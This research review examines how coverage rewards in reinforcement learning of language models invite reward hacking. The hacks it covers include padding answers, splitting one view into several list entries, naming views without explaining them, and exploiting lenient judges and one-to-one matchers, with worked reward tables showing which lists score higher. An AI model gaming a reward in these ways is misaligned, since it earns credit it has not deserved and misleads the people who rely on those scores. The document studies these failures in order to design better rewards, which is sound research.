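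Training lengthened answers more when the weaker judge gave the rewards. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weaker judge and 2.8 times as long with the stronger one. In science, they became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. Overall quality also fell less with the stronger judge, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Since the runs within each field differed only in the judge, this is fairly good evidence that a judge that credits criteria too readily encourages longer answers. However, each setting was run only once, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that they lacked the computing power to repeat the runs.

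Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical model on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The effects were weaker. Answers became 1.7 times as long, conciseness fell by 1.38 points and overall quality fell by 0.24. They link this to the better balance of HealthBench, which puts 22.5% of its weight on avoidance. That could explain the smaller gap in rubric scores, but not the smaller changes in length or in the ratings given without a rubric. The model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so those differences must come from the questions.

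### What carries over to contested questions

The same incentive applies to coverage rewards. A plain coverage reward gives credit only for what an answer includes, not for what it avoids, which makes it even more one-sided than the medical and science rubrics. The finding about weak judges probably applies too, because a lenient matcher, like a lenient rubric judge, gives credit for content that an answer doesn't properly contain.

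It is harder to predict how much longer answers would get. The medical and science rubrics have about 26 criteria per prompt, while many questions about values have between five and ten reference perspectives. A model that covers five views has little left to gain from adding more, especially under OP-GRPO's stepped reward, which stops increasing at 80% coverage. But OP-GRPO's answers kept getting longer without the uniqueness reward, so having little left to gain may not stop the growth.

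The loss of factual correctness applies to pluralistic answers only by analogy, as does the falling precision of longer biographies. The overall preference for the original model may not apply to pluralistic answers either. Their main purpose is to cover several views, so readers might accept a greater loss of conciseness than the medical judges did in exchange for more complete answers.

The evidence for the proposed cause is also only correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues stress. When they compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, the share of presence-based criteria met had a correlation of 0.525 with answer length, while the share of avoidance criteria met had almost no correlation with it. They did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so they can't say how much shorter the answers would be if avoidance counted for more. Fu and colleagues did retrain with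 different rewards, but they varied the weight on distinctness, which is only one of the things an answer should get right.

Their tests also could not have detected the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because GPT-5.4 did not rate the answers on conciseness or relevance, the two dimensions on which the medical answers lost most. It rated them on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 4.540 out of 5, compared with 4.137 for the prompted version.

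## How can a list of positions earn more than its content deserves?

Lists have an advantage with a matcher because each entry is a separate chance to match a reference. Each entry also puts one idea in one sentence, as the references do, while a sentence of connected prose often combines or contrasts two views. This advantage doesn't depend on whether a judge likes how lists look.

The good answer on compulsory voting fits four views into three sentences, because its first sentence gives two, duty and equal voice. If each sentence were entered as one list item, OP-GRPO's one-to-one matching would let the answer cover at most three of the five references. Splitting the first sentence in two would raise that limit to four without adding an idea. That split is harmless because the sentence contains two views, but it becomes a problem when a model splits a single view.

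### One view under several labels

OP-GRPO's training data comes from ValuePrism, which sorts perspectives into the overlapping categories of values, rights and duties. Fu and colleagues show a situation where the same objection about property rights appears in several perspectives, framed as law in some and as morality in others.

Their trained model writes lists of the same kind. One example answer, about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, has 13 entries: six values, then three rights, then four duties. Under both "Right to property" and "Duty not to steal", the objection is that stealing takes what belongs to someone else without permission. Under both "Rule of law" and "Duty to uphold the law", the objection is that theft is a crime. Each pair gives the reader the same reason twice. A right and a duty could provide different reasons, since a person may think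 theft is wrong without thinking that a corrupt government has any right to the money, but the entries don't draw that distinction.

Both entries can match only if the references also contain the property objection twice, under two labels. In that case, a model has to repeat the objection to get full coverage. Fu and colleagues removed duplicates from the references, but about one situation in eleven still had some, and there a model can earn two matches for one view.

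### Matching each entry to one reference

The simplest way to match a list to the references is to assign each entry to the most similar reference, provided the similarity passes a threshold. Several entries can then match the same reference, which Fu and colleagues call many-to-one matching. They replaced this method with mutual-best greedy matching (MBGM), which allows each entry and each reference at most one match.

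The table below has four entries on compulsory voting and three of the references. The similarity scores are invented.

| Entry in the answer | Duty | Equal voice | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic duty: citizens owe it to one another to vote | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Legal obligation: the state may require voting, as it requires jury service | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Higher turnout: fines bring out people who rarely vote | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
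| Personal freedom: people may refuse to vote | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the simple method assigns the first three entries to Duty and the last to Liberty. If the program counts matched pairs, it finds four matches for three references, so the view about duty gets extra credit for being split across entries. If it counts distinct references, it finds two and misses that the turnout entry also fits Equal voice.

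MBGM works through the same table as follows:

1. **Keyword masking.** Before calculating similarities, the program replaces frequent words from the question, such as "voting", with placeholders. Otherwise, every entry would resemble every reference simply because they share a topic. The scores above stand for similarities after masking.
2. **Threshold.** The program discards every score below 0.70, which leaves six.
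3. **Mutual best pair.** It takes the highest remaining score, 0.91 for Civic duty and Duty. The pair counts only if each is the other's best match, which is true here.
4. **Removal.** It deletes the Civic duty row and the Duty column, so no other entry can claim that reference.
5. **Repetition.** It matches Personal freedom with Liberty at 0.88, then Higher turnout with Equal voice at 0.71, and stops because no valid score remains.

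Coverage is three out of three, and Legal obligation has no partner. In this case MBGM corrects both errors of the simple method.

Removal can also create an error. Suppose the answer had no Personal freedom entry. Once Civic duty had been matched to the Duty reference, the highest remaining score would be 0.72, for Legal obligation and Liberty. The program would accept the pair and credit the answer with an objection to compulsion that it never makes. The simple method avoids this because it considers only each entry's best reference. One-to-one matching stops a duplicate from earning credit twice for the same view, but it can match the duplicate to a different view that sounds similar.

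### How much the matching rule matters in training

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without MBGM. They also varied whether the embedding model behind the matcher was the standard version or one they had fine-tuned to recognise when two perspectives make the same point. A separate NLI model measured coverage afterwards:

| Matching method | Embedding model | Coverage, 5 references | Coverage, 10 references |
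|---|---|---|---|
| MBGM | Fine-tuned | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| Simple | Fine-tuned | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| MBGM | Standard | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Simple | Standard | 30.1 | 25.2 |

MBGM added 15.2 points with the fine-tuned embedding model and five references, and it helped in every other comparison too. With neither improvement, the trained model scored 30.1, while the untrained model scored 33.2 when explicitly asked for several perspectives. Training on coverage with a poor matcher can therefore be worse than not training on it at all.

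The NLI model played no part in training, so the gain can't come simply from more generous counting. But the comparison switches the whole procedure on or off, so it doesn't separate the effects of keyword masking and one-to-one matching. It also reports coverage, not the number of entries, so it can't show whether simple matching led to more splitting.

A separate test used paraphrased perspectives whose correct matches were known, and counted a case as right only if every match was right. The fine-tuned matcher scored 0.990 when there were no more entries than references, and 0.867 in the tests designed for surplus entries. The surplus may not explain the drop, because accuracy did not fall steadily as entries were added. Against three references, it was 0.875 with three entries, 0.825 with four and 0.900 with five. The best language model, Qwen3-8B, did worse than the matcher on the same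 tests, falling from 0.945 to 0.600.

Over-listing can earn undeserved credit when the matcher pairs an entry that belongs to no reference with a reference that no entry expresses. This is the most important case for over-listing, but neither part of the test covers it, because every entry had a correct partner in the first part and every reference had one in the second. The rate of this error is therefore unknown.

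### Surplus entries cost nothing

When a list has more entries than there are references, MBGM leaves the extra entries unmatched. At least five of the ten entries in the video game answer therefore added no coverage, but they didn't lower the score either.

The table shows how much reward this gains under OP-GRPO's stepped rewards, for a question with five references. The last column adds the format reward, assuming that every answer follows the format perfectly and that the repeat penalty applies to the list with duplicates.

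| List | Matches | Coverage reward | Uniqueness reward | Total before format | Total with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five entries, all distinct | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Ten entries, all distinct | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Ten entries, all distinct | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Ten entries, seven distinct | 3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Extending the list from five to ten distinct entries doesn't lower the reward, even if all five additions are irrelevant. If one of them happens to match, the reward rises by 0.3.

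Duplicate entries can make the long list lose. Before the format reward, ten entries with three matches score 1.3 against the short list's 1.2, although only seven of the ten are distinct. The short list then gains 0.2 for format, but the repeat penalty takes that reward away from the long list, which loses by 1.3 to 1.4. A model that splits one view into several entries therefore scores higher if it words them differently enough to escape the penalty, because the long list then wins by 1.5 to 1.4.

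The same figures show roughly when a longer list raises the score. One duplicate among ten entries loses 0.1 in uniqueness and, if the penalty applies, another 0.2 in format. One extra match adds 0.3, unless coverage has already reached 80%. If a longer list brings at most one duplicate and at most one extra match, and the penalty applies, it raises the score on average when the match is more likely than the duplicate. Without the penalty, the match only has to be more than a third as likely as the duplicate. An irrelevant entry or a long explanation doesn't lower the score in either case.

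*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tested such a reward while training Qwen-2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. This version of the reward measured only recall, the share of the necessary calls that the model made. The model learned to make 18.33 calls per question, although correct solutions needed 3.15 on average, and about half of its calls were repeats. Recall reached 98.25%, but precision fell to 19.70%, and in 97% of cases the model used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. Adding a precision term to the reward prevented this.

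The chemistry result applies to lists of views only by analogy, and OP-GRPO would probably produce a milder version of the effect. Fu and colleagues' model was first trained to imitate example answers, so it already tended to write lists of a certain length, while the chemistry model had no such training on example solutions. OP-GRPO also penalises repeats, unlike the chemistry reward.

A recall score can be accurate on text that was not optimized for it and still be a poor training target. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques of answers with critiques that people had written. On 49 hand-labelled examples, recall identified the good critiques at least as accurately as F1, a score that combines precision and recall, whichever model did the comparing. They still chose F1 for training, partly because recall tended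 to cause reward hacking.

Tests of question-answering systems charged for surplus entries long before anyone trained language models on coverage. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, describes questions that ask for a list, such as the books that Franz Kafka wrote. The score combines precision and recall with equal weight, and only correct, distinct entries count towards either:

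F = 2 × correct, distinct entries ÷ (all entries + all known answers)

If each match in the reward table counts as a correct, distinct entry, the five-entry list scores 0.40 on a combination of precision and recall. A ten-entry list scores 0.27 with two matches and 0.40 with three, so the third match only offsets the penalty for the five extra entries. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) builds a similar combination into a training reward.

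### Would a fixed number of entries help?

A trainer could also fix the number of entries in the list. Adding entries could then no longer raise the score, because an irrelevant entry would take the place of one that might have matched the references. Splitting one position into two would also waste an entry, unless the references split it the same way.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give exactly three distinct answers and rewarded it for each correct one. Because the number of answers was fixed, the model could not gain by listing more. In medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, about 79% of the diagnoses it listed were correct, compared with 31% for the untrained model when asked for three.

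It is hard to choose how many answers a model should list. When Puri and colleagues trained versions that gave two, three, four and five diagnoses, the average number of correct ones rose with each increase, so the shorter lists had been leaving out valid diagnoses. They also tested questions with one correct answer and some of the evidence removed, where at least two of the three answers had to be wrong. Listing alternatives is a sensible way to express uncertainty about a fact, but on a contested question with only two serious positions, a model that must list three would have to invent the third or split it off from one of the others.

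Requiring a fixed number of entries would work poorly on Fu and colleagues' test set because the number of references varies between questions. With exactly five entries per answer and one match per entry, average coverage could not exceed about 68%, even for a perfect model (own calculation). With exactly ten entries, full coverage would be possible on most questions, but at least 22% of all entries would have no reference left to match. The TREC questions varied even more, from two correct answers to 41, with an average of 8.8. A fixed number also conflicts with Sorensen and colleagues' standard of including every reasonable answer. Because it limits only the number of entries, the model could still pad each explanation.

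A trainer could set the number of positions separately for each question. *RecoAtlas* (2026), a test for shopping-recommendation agents, requires exactly as many distinct products as the reference set contains and gives a reward of −1 to any list that breaks the rule. Precision and recall are then equal, and every irrelevant product takes a place that a match could have filled. For contested questions, the trainer could take the number from the reference list, but a user would have no such list. A model that always received the number in training would not have learned to judge how many reasonable views there are.

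The alternative is to let the number of entries vary and penalize wrong ones. *A²Search* (2025) did this for ambiguous factual questions with a reward based partly on F1. When F1 had a weight of 0.8, the model gave close to one answer per question throughout training. At 0.4, it settled on a moderate number. At 0.2, the penalty was weak, because an imperfect list still received at least 0.8. The model gave so few answers at the highest weight partly because more than half of the training questions had only one valid answer. Fu and colleagues' situations all have at least five references, so the same weight would push less strongly towards short lists, and a trainer would have to find a suitable weight by experiment.

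## Can stock phrases and named views earn credit without substance?

A penalty for wrong entries doesn't apply to an entry that names a listed view without explaining it. Such an entry earns credit if the matcher counts a view as present when it is only named.

### From a mention to a fair statement

An answer can treat a view at four levels: it can mention the view, state its claim, give the reasons for the claim, or present the whole view in a form its holders would accept. The table applies these levels to the liberty objection to compulsory voting. In the reference, the objection is that the right to vote includes the right to abstain, and a fine punishes people for using that right. The verdicts are predictions based on how each kind of matcher works, not test results.

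| Level | Sentence in the answer | NLI model | Embedding model | Lenient model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Libertarians take their own position on compulsory voting. | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Claim | Libertarians oppose fining people who stay at home. | No | Probably | Yes |
| Reasons | Libertarians oppose the fine because it punishes people for using their right to abstain, which is part of the right to vote. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
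| Fair statement | For some people, staying away is a considered verdict on all the candidates, and a fine penalises that choice as if it were laziness. | Uncertain | Probably | Yes |

The NLI model should reject the first two sentences because neither includes a right to abstain. It may also reject the fair statement, because that explains the view in words that the reference doesn't use. A sentence close to the reference is the most likely to match, even if a person who refuses to vote would recognise their view more readily in the fair statement.

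A yes-or-no matcher gives the same credit to every sentence it accepts, so if it accepts the bare name of a view, adding reasons earns nothing extra. This alone doesn't push a model towards bare names, because answers with and without reasons would tie. But when extra words are a disadvantage, for example under a length limit, a model can gain by leaving out reasons to make room for more names.

The phrase "some argue that" raises a separate problem for NLI. Strictly speaking, "some argue that fines are unjust" doesn't entail that fines are unjust, because it only reports what people say. But a matcher that applied this rule would also reject most of the good answer, which attributes its views to supporters and opponents. A usable matcher must ignore the attribution, so "some argue" neither earns nor loses credit. A template earns credit only if the short clause after the phrase is enough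 for a match.

### What judges credit by mistake

The best evidence on undeserved credit comes from the medical and science experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained models with a weak and a strong judge. They collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and all three evaluating models rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the models' explanations, then explained in one sentence why the judge was wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into types.

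Partial satisfaction of a criterion accounted for 36.0% of cases, treating implicit content as explicit for 34.6%, and imprecise matching for 29.4%. The table divides these three groups into narrower types and gives an invented example of each from the voting question.

| Type of mistake | Share of cases | Voting example that would earn undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|
| Partial: one of two required parts is missing | 32.9% | "Libertarians defend a right to abstain", with nothing about the fine |
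| Partial: too few items from a required list | 3.1% (own calculation) | "Libertarians and epistemic democrats object", where the criterion requires three objections |
| Implicit: the judge infers a claim that the answer never makes | 17.9% | "Libertarians take a distinct position" |
| Implicit: the claim is present but its reason or qualification is missing | 16.6% | "Libertarians oppose fines" |
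| Imprecise: the judge accepts a related but different idea | 8.3% (own calculation) | "Electoral reformers want a fairer way to count votes", credited as a call for easier voting |
| Imprecise: the judge checks only the topic | 21.1% | "Electoral reformers have views on turnout", credited as the same call |

An answer that only names a view would benefit most when a judge infers claims the answer doesn't state or checks only the topic. Together these make up 39.0% of the mistakes. A template answer that gives claims without reasons would benefit when a judge overlooks missing parts or missing reasons, which make up 49.5%. These figures are shares of the mistakes, not the chance that a judge will credit a given name or template, and they apply to contested questions only by analogy.

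The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The results therefore don't suggest that a more capable judge is more prone to inferred claims, even though it knows more about what libertarians usually think. A better judge would probably reduce the credit earned by name-dropping without eliminating any one type of mistake.

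Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how often new credit was wrong. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had started crediting since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three evaluating models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

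The wrong share could have risen under the weak judge even if the model had stopped finding new tricks. Once a model has made most of the real improvements within its reach, more of the new credit comes from the judge's random errors. But random errors alone wouldn't keep pushing the total up, and the weak judge's scores kept rising after the evaluating models' scores had levelled off. The wrong share also climbed by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

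These rates depend on three language models being right. Counting credit as wrong only when all three reject it is a cautious test, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds. But on a separate set of answers, the models' unanimous verdicts scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts, so some of the "wrong" credit may have been deserved.

### How the wording of a criterion lets names through

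The judges had clear instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, but their most common mistake was still to give credit when parts were missing. The instructions make an exception for criteria with "such as", "for example" or "including", where one of the listed examples is enough. An answer that gave either objection would therefore get full credit on a criterion asking for "objections to fines, such as the right to abstain and the risk of careless votes".

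*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's replies into smaller claims. Splitting references the same way would help with scoring answers that leave out part of a view. The liberty reference would become two claims, that people have a right to abstain and that a fine punishes them for using it, and an answer with only the first would earn half the credit. An answer could still state both claims without showing how they connect, and a judge that fills in unstated claims could still give full credit to an answer that only names the view.

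Some matching instructions explicitly allow such inferences. When Fu and colleagues tested language models as matchers, they prompted the models to find perspectives that an answer represents directly or "indirectly through implied reasoning". A judge that credits "libertarians take a distinct position" is arguably following that instruction. This prompt did not affect OP-GRPO's training, which used the embedding-based matcher.

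*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* used an even looser check on yes-or-no questions, labelling an answer "both" if it gives information from the positive and the negative side. The templated answer on compulsory voting would probably pass. Such a loose check does little harm in a study that only compares finished models, but as a training reward it would give credit to a single sentence that mentions both sides.

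Model judges may also misread the grammar of a template. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can count and match opinions in arguments, found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints and misclassify concessive structures, which grant one point before making another. For example, "Although some people value the freedom to abstain, voting is a duty" mentions the liberty view only to set it aside. A judge with these weaknesses might credit the sentence with fully stating both views, although the benchmark didn't test models as judges.

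### A template the designers chose

OP-GRPO deliberately rewards a stock phrase. Its format reward includes up to 0.05 for the share of entries that follow the pattern "In the perspective of (name), (explanation)", and up to another 0.05 for the share of those names that reappear in the summary. The maximum total reward is 2.0, so each of these contributes at most 2.5% of that maximum.

Fu and colleagues chose the pattern because their matcher is less reliable on answers with arbitrary structures, such as a mixture of bullet points and free text. The references have the same form, which also makes comparison easier. A trained model that writes this way is doing what its designers intended, so the phrase isn't evidence of reward hacking. The pressure to keep to the expected structure also goes beyond the 0.05, because the program calculates coverage only from entries it can extract.

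The drawback of this choice is that a program can easily check that text follows a name, but not that the text explains anything. For example, "In the perspective of liberty, freedom is important" fits the pattern. Names could also help an entry match a reference. When Fu and colleagues cleaned their data, they removed the opening phrase and the name before comparing perspectives. If the reward calculation leaves them in, an entry called "Right to privacy" will look more like a reference with the same name, whatever its explanation contains. Keyword masking wouldn't prevent this, since it covers only words from the question.

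The reward for reusing names comes closer to giving credit for mere mentions. Coverage depends on the list, so the summary's explanations earn nothing, and a summary that only repeated every name would get the full 0.05. The trained models don't seem to have done this, because their summaries' NLI scores rose during training. In the answer about playing video games, the summary supports "personal growth" with a reason, that games can teach skills such as strategic thinking. For "right to privacy", it only restates the claim by saying that people should be free to play in private without interference.

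The sample answers contain stock phrases. Fu and colleagues print three summaries, and two of them open by announcing many perspectives or lenses, "each highlighting different values and priorities". "Some may argue" appears in both of the full examples. The coverage reward ignores the summary, so it didn't directly reinforce that opening. The model more likely picked up the opening from the example answers it first learned to imitate, which another language model had written.

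Three samples can't show how common such phrases are, or whether training made them more common. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues report how often their models wrote "some argue, others argue" before and after training. A count from the trained model alone wouldn't show that training caused the phrasing, because Feng and colleagues saw rigid two-sided phrasing in models that had no coverage reward. We therefore don't know how coverage training affects these templates, though judges' mistakes show how a template could raise an answer's score.

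### Asking the people who hold the views

OvertonBench comes closest to testing the fourth level, because it asks people whether an answer represents their own view. The version that Poole-Dayan and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 had 1,208 participants and 60 questions. Fifteen of the questions are political, and the other 45 concern values in areas such as family, work and religion.

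Each participant took three questions. For each one, they did the following:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They rated how far each of the eight models' answers represented their perspective, from 1 ("Not at all represented") to 5 ("Fully represented").
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

A program uses votes to group people who agree with the same statements, and each group counts as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group rates it at least 4 on average. No one has to write a reference sentence, so an answer can't gain by copying the wording of one.

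By this measure, the models averaged only 0.35 to 0.41. Even when Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a view as covered if any of the eight answers represented it, the score was 0.687. On gun control, one answer covered two of the six groups and the other seven covered none.

These raters would presumably give a low score to an answer that only names their view, but OvertonBench didn't test that. Its question also doesn't distinguish between the four levels. A rater might give a 4 to a sentence that states their claim without a reason, or a 2 to a fair account of their view because they dislike the rest of the answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of verbosity and hedging to future work, so their results can't show how much people mind a template.

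### A judge that looks for inclusion

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect repeatedly during development, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated version. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts a participant's rating of one answer from their written view and their ratings of the other seven. When the researchers replaced the human ratings with these predictions, one model at a time, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking.

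In their adapted test, Fu and colleagues have the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check whether an answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's written view. The original question was whether a single user would feel that the whole answer represents them. They argue that this often favours answers that take one side, which would put models trained to present many views at a disadvantage.

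The threshold could cause this. Suppose five groups of equal size all rate a balanced answer 3.5. No rating reaches 4, so the answer scores 0. A one-sided answer rated 4.5 by two groups and 1.5 by the other three scores 0.4. In a milder, real case, one model's answer to the climate policy question represented only the majority in favour of regulation. It scored 0.25, and none of the other seven answers scored higher.

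Other results make the concern less pressing. Participants rated how far an answer represented their view, not whether they could have written all of it, so they could give a balanced answer full marks. An answer that covered exactly one group per question would average 0.169, and all eight models scored at least twice that. This suggests that one answer can satisfy several groups, although some of those groups may hold similar views. Participants approved of 49% of the statements they voted on that came from outside their own group.

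The modified judge compares two texts, so it can detect whether an answer includes a view but no longer whether the person who holds that view would accept how the answer puts it. The human ratings don't validate the modified judge either, because the correlation of 0.88 was measured with a different prompt and model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether views are included, not whether people feel represented, and they present the test as an adjusted setting rather than a replacement. Their scores therefore can't be compared with the original OvertonBench scores, even though both run from 0 to 1.

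Inclusion is still a stricter test here than a topic match. The judge gives 2 for vague overlap, 3 for a matching view that is buried or diluted, and 4 only for a match that is clear and sufficiently prominent. An answer that just lists camps should fail. A templated sentence such as "some argue that fines violate the freedom to abstain" might pass, because it clearly matches the view of a person who wrote the same thing, and the scoring guide doesn't require reasons.

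The leading model also changes with the matcher. On the NLI test, Fu and colleagues' trained Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 and GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives, scored 39.2. Under the modified judge, GPT-5.4 led by 0.441 to 0.428. The two tests also use different questions, and only the NLI test shares a dataset with the trained model's training, so the reversal doesn't prove that the model's format inflated its NLI score.

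## How does this compare with length and format bias in human-feedback training?

Language models were learning to write longer answers before anyone rewarded them for coverage, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Many reward models, and many language models that act as judges, score longer answers higher than their content warrants. Answers also get longer under a coverage reward, but the cause is different and so is the remedy needed.

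### How a reward model learns to favour length

A reward model gives every answer a score, r. Training usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Length is not part of the training formula, but if the longer answer is chosen more often than the shorter one, the model can make fewer mistakes by scoring longer answers higher. Length is also much easier to detect than accuracy or good reasoning.

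In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured the effect on three datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, votes on a technical question site decided which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a language model followed instructions to write better and worse replies. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and used its scores to train a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used before GRPO.

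| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the rewards correlated strongly with length. WebGPT favoured them least but had the strongest correlation, probably because the reward model could learn little else from it. The model's accuracy there was only about six points better than always choosing the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues also found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs. The longer answer was preferred in most of the pairs they predicted confidently, and the shorter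 answer was preferred in most of the pairs they got confidently wrong.

For the last row, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. The 2% figure for WebGPT is fragile because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When they held the model closer to its starting point, the share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15.1%, so length still accounted for most of it.

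They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On Stack and RLCD, the length rule did slightly better than the reward model. Even if the judges liked long answers, that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer WebGPT answers than the length rule did but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length may therefore have made the answers more descriptive as well as longer, provided the model stayed close to its starting point.

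Balancing the training data by length helped in some cases. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length almost disappeared, and the model trained on the new rewards wrote shorter answers than it had before that training. The judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

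### Lists and bold text

Reward models can learn to favour a layout in the same way. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers containing a list, removed the list formatting, and tested which version various models chose. An unbiased model would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the list in about 76% of 200 pairs, and six open models chose it between 50% and 93.5% of the time.

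Zhang and colleagues also showed how little data can create this preference. They trained a reward model on comparisons without any lists, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other did not:

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for lists |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
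| 1.40% | 79.5% |

Their full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs (own calculation). This first addition produced most of the effect.

How strongly a model exploits such a preference depends partly on the training method. In offline training, the reward model ranks a fixed set of answers once. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers and receiving new scores, so layouts that score well become more common in the next round. Zhang and colleagues found that two online methods produced more lists and bold text than offline training did. GRPO is also online, so a model trained with it to cover many perspectives can build on small scoring advantages in the same way.

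### What newer reward models and judges prefer

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find these biases, although not always in the same direction. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the choices of reward models and model judges with people's choices.

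The reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of cases and the more verbose one in 60.1%. The stronger preference for structure isn't more worrying, because people also usually chose the structured answer, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases. On vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues define a vague answer as one that makes many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones, which also describes the templated answer on compulsory voting. However, they tested vagueness on questions about language-processing research, where a specific answer is usually available.

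Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then trained the reward models on new pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length, and rose slightly for lists.

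Corrections for length bias can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with a wrong answer and a correct one, in either a concise version (about 170 words) or a verbose version (about 480). An unbiased model would pick the correct answer equally often whether it was concise or verbose. An older model did better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models did worse, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this may have reversed the bias.

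Removing length bias may also leave a preference for detail. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge answers to questions about images. In one example, the question is about the name of a park, which the image doesn't show. The judge prefers an answer with an invented name to one stating that the name isn't visible, although the same model answers correctly when asked directly.

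Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. They measure it as a judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, the gap was 59 points. Given its overall accuracy of about 66%, GPT-4o must have agreed with people on only about 26% of the pairs where they preferred the less informative answer (own calculation). Harder questions alone can't explain this, because random guessing would have achieved 50%. After Zou and colleagues equalised the answers' lengths, the gap was still 44.6 points.

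These were image questions with checkable answers, so the result carries over to contested questions only by analogy. If it does, a judge might favour an answer that invents a position, or attributes one to the wrong group, over an honest answer that gives fewer views.

### A learned error and a built-in incentive

An RLHF reward model's preference for length comes from its data, and different data can weaken or even reverse it, as Fein and colleagues' newer models show. A coverage reward's incentive comes from its formula, so there are no comparisons to rebalance.

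Suppose an answer covers four of five references, and the model can think of one more view that has a 10% chance of being the fifth. Adding it raises expected coverage by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and can't lower coverage. A perfect matcher wouldn't change this calculation, because the model still wouldn't know which views are on the list. The best strategy is therefore to include every view that might be on it. Only a different formula would change this strategy, such as one that also counts Wu and Bodhwani's validity.

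A perfect matcher removes the credit for empty text. The table gives predictions of how each kind of addition affects the score. The predictions for learned reward models assume one that gives longer answers higher scores.

| Added text | Learned reward model | Coverage, perfect matcher | Coverage, unreliable judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing reference view | Rises | Rises | Usually rises |
| A view that is not on the list | Rises | No change | No change, or rises by mistake |
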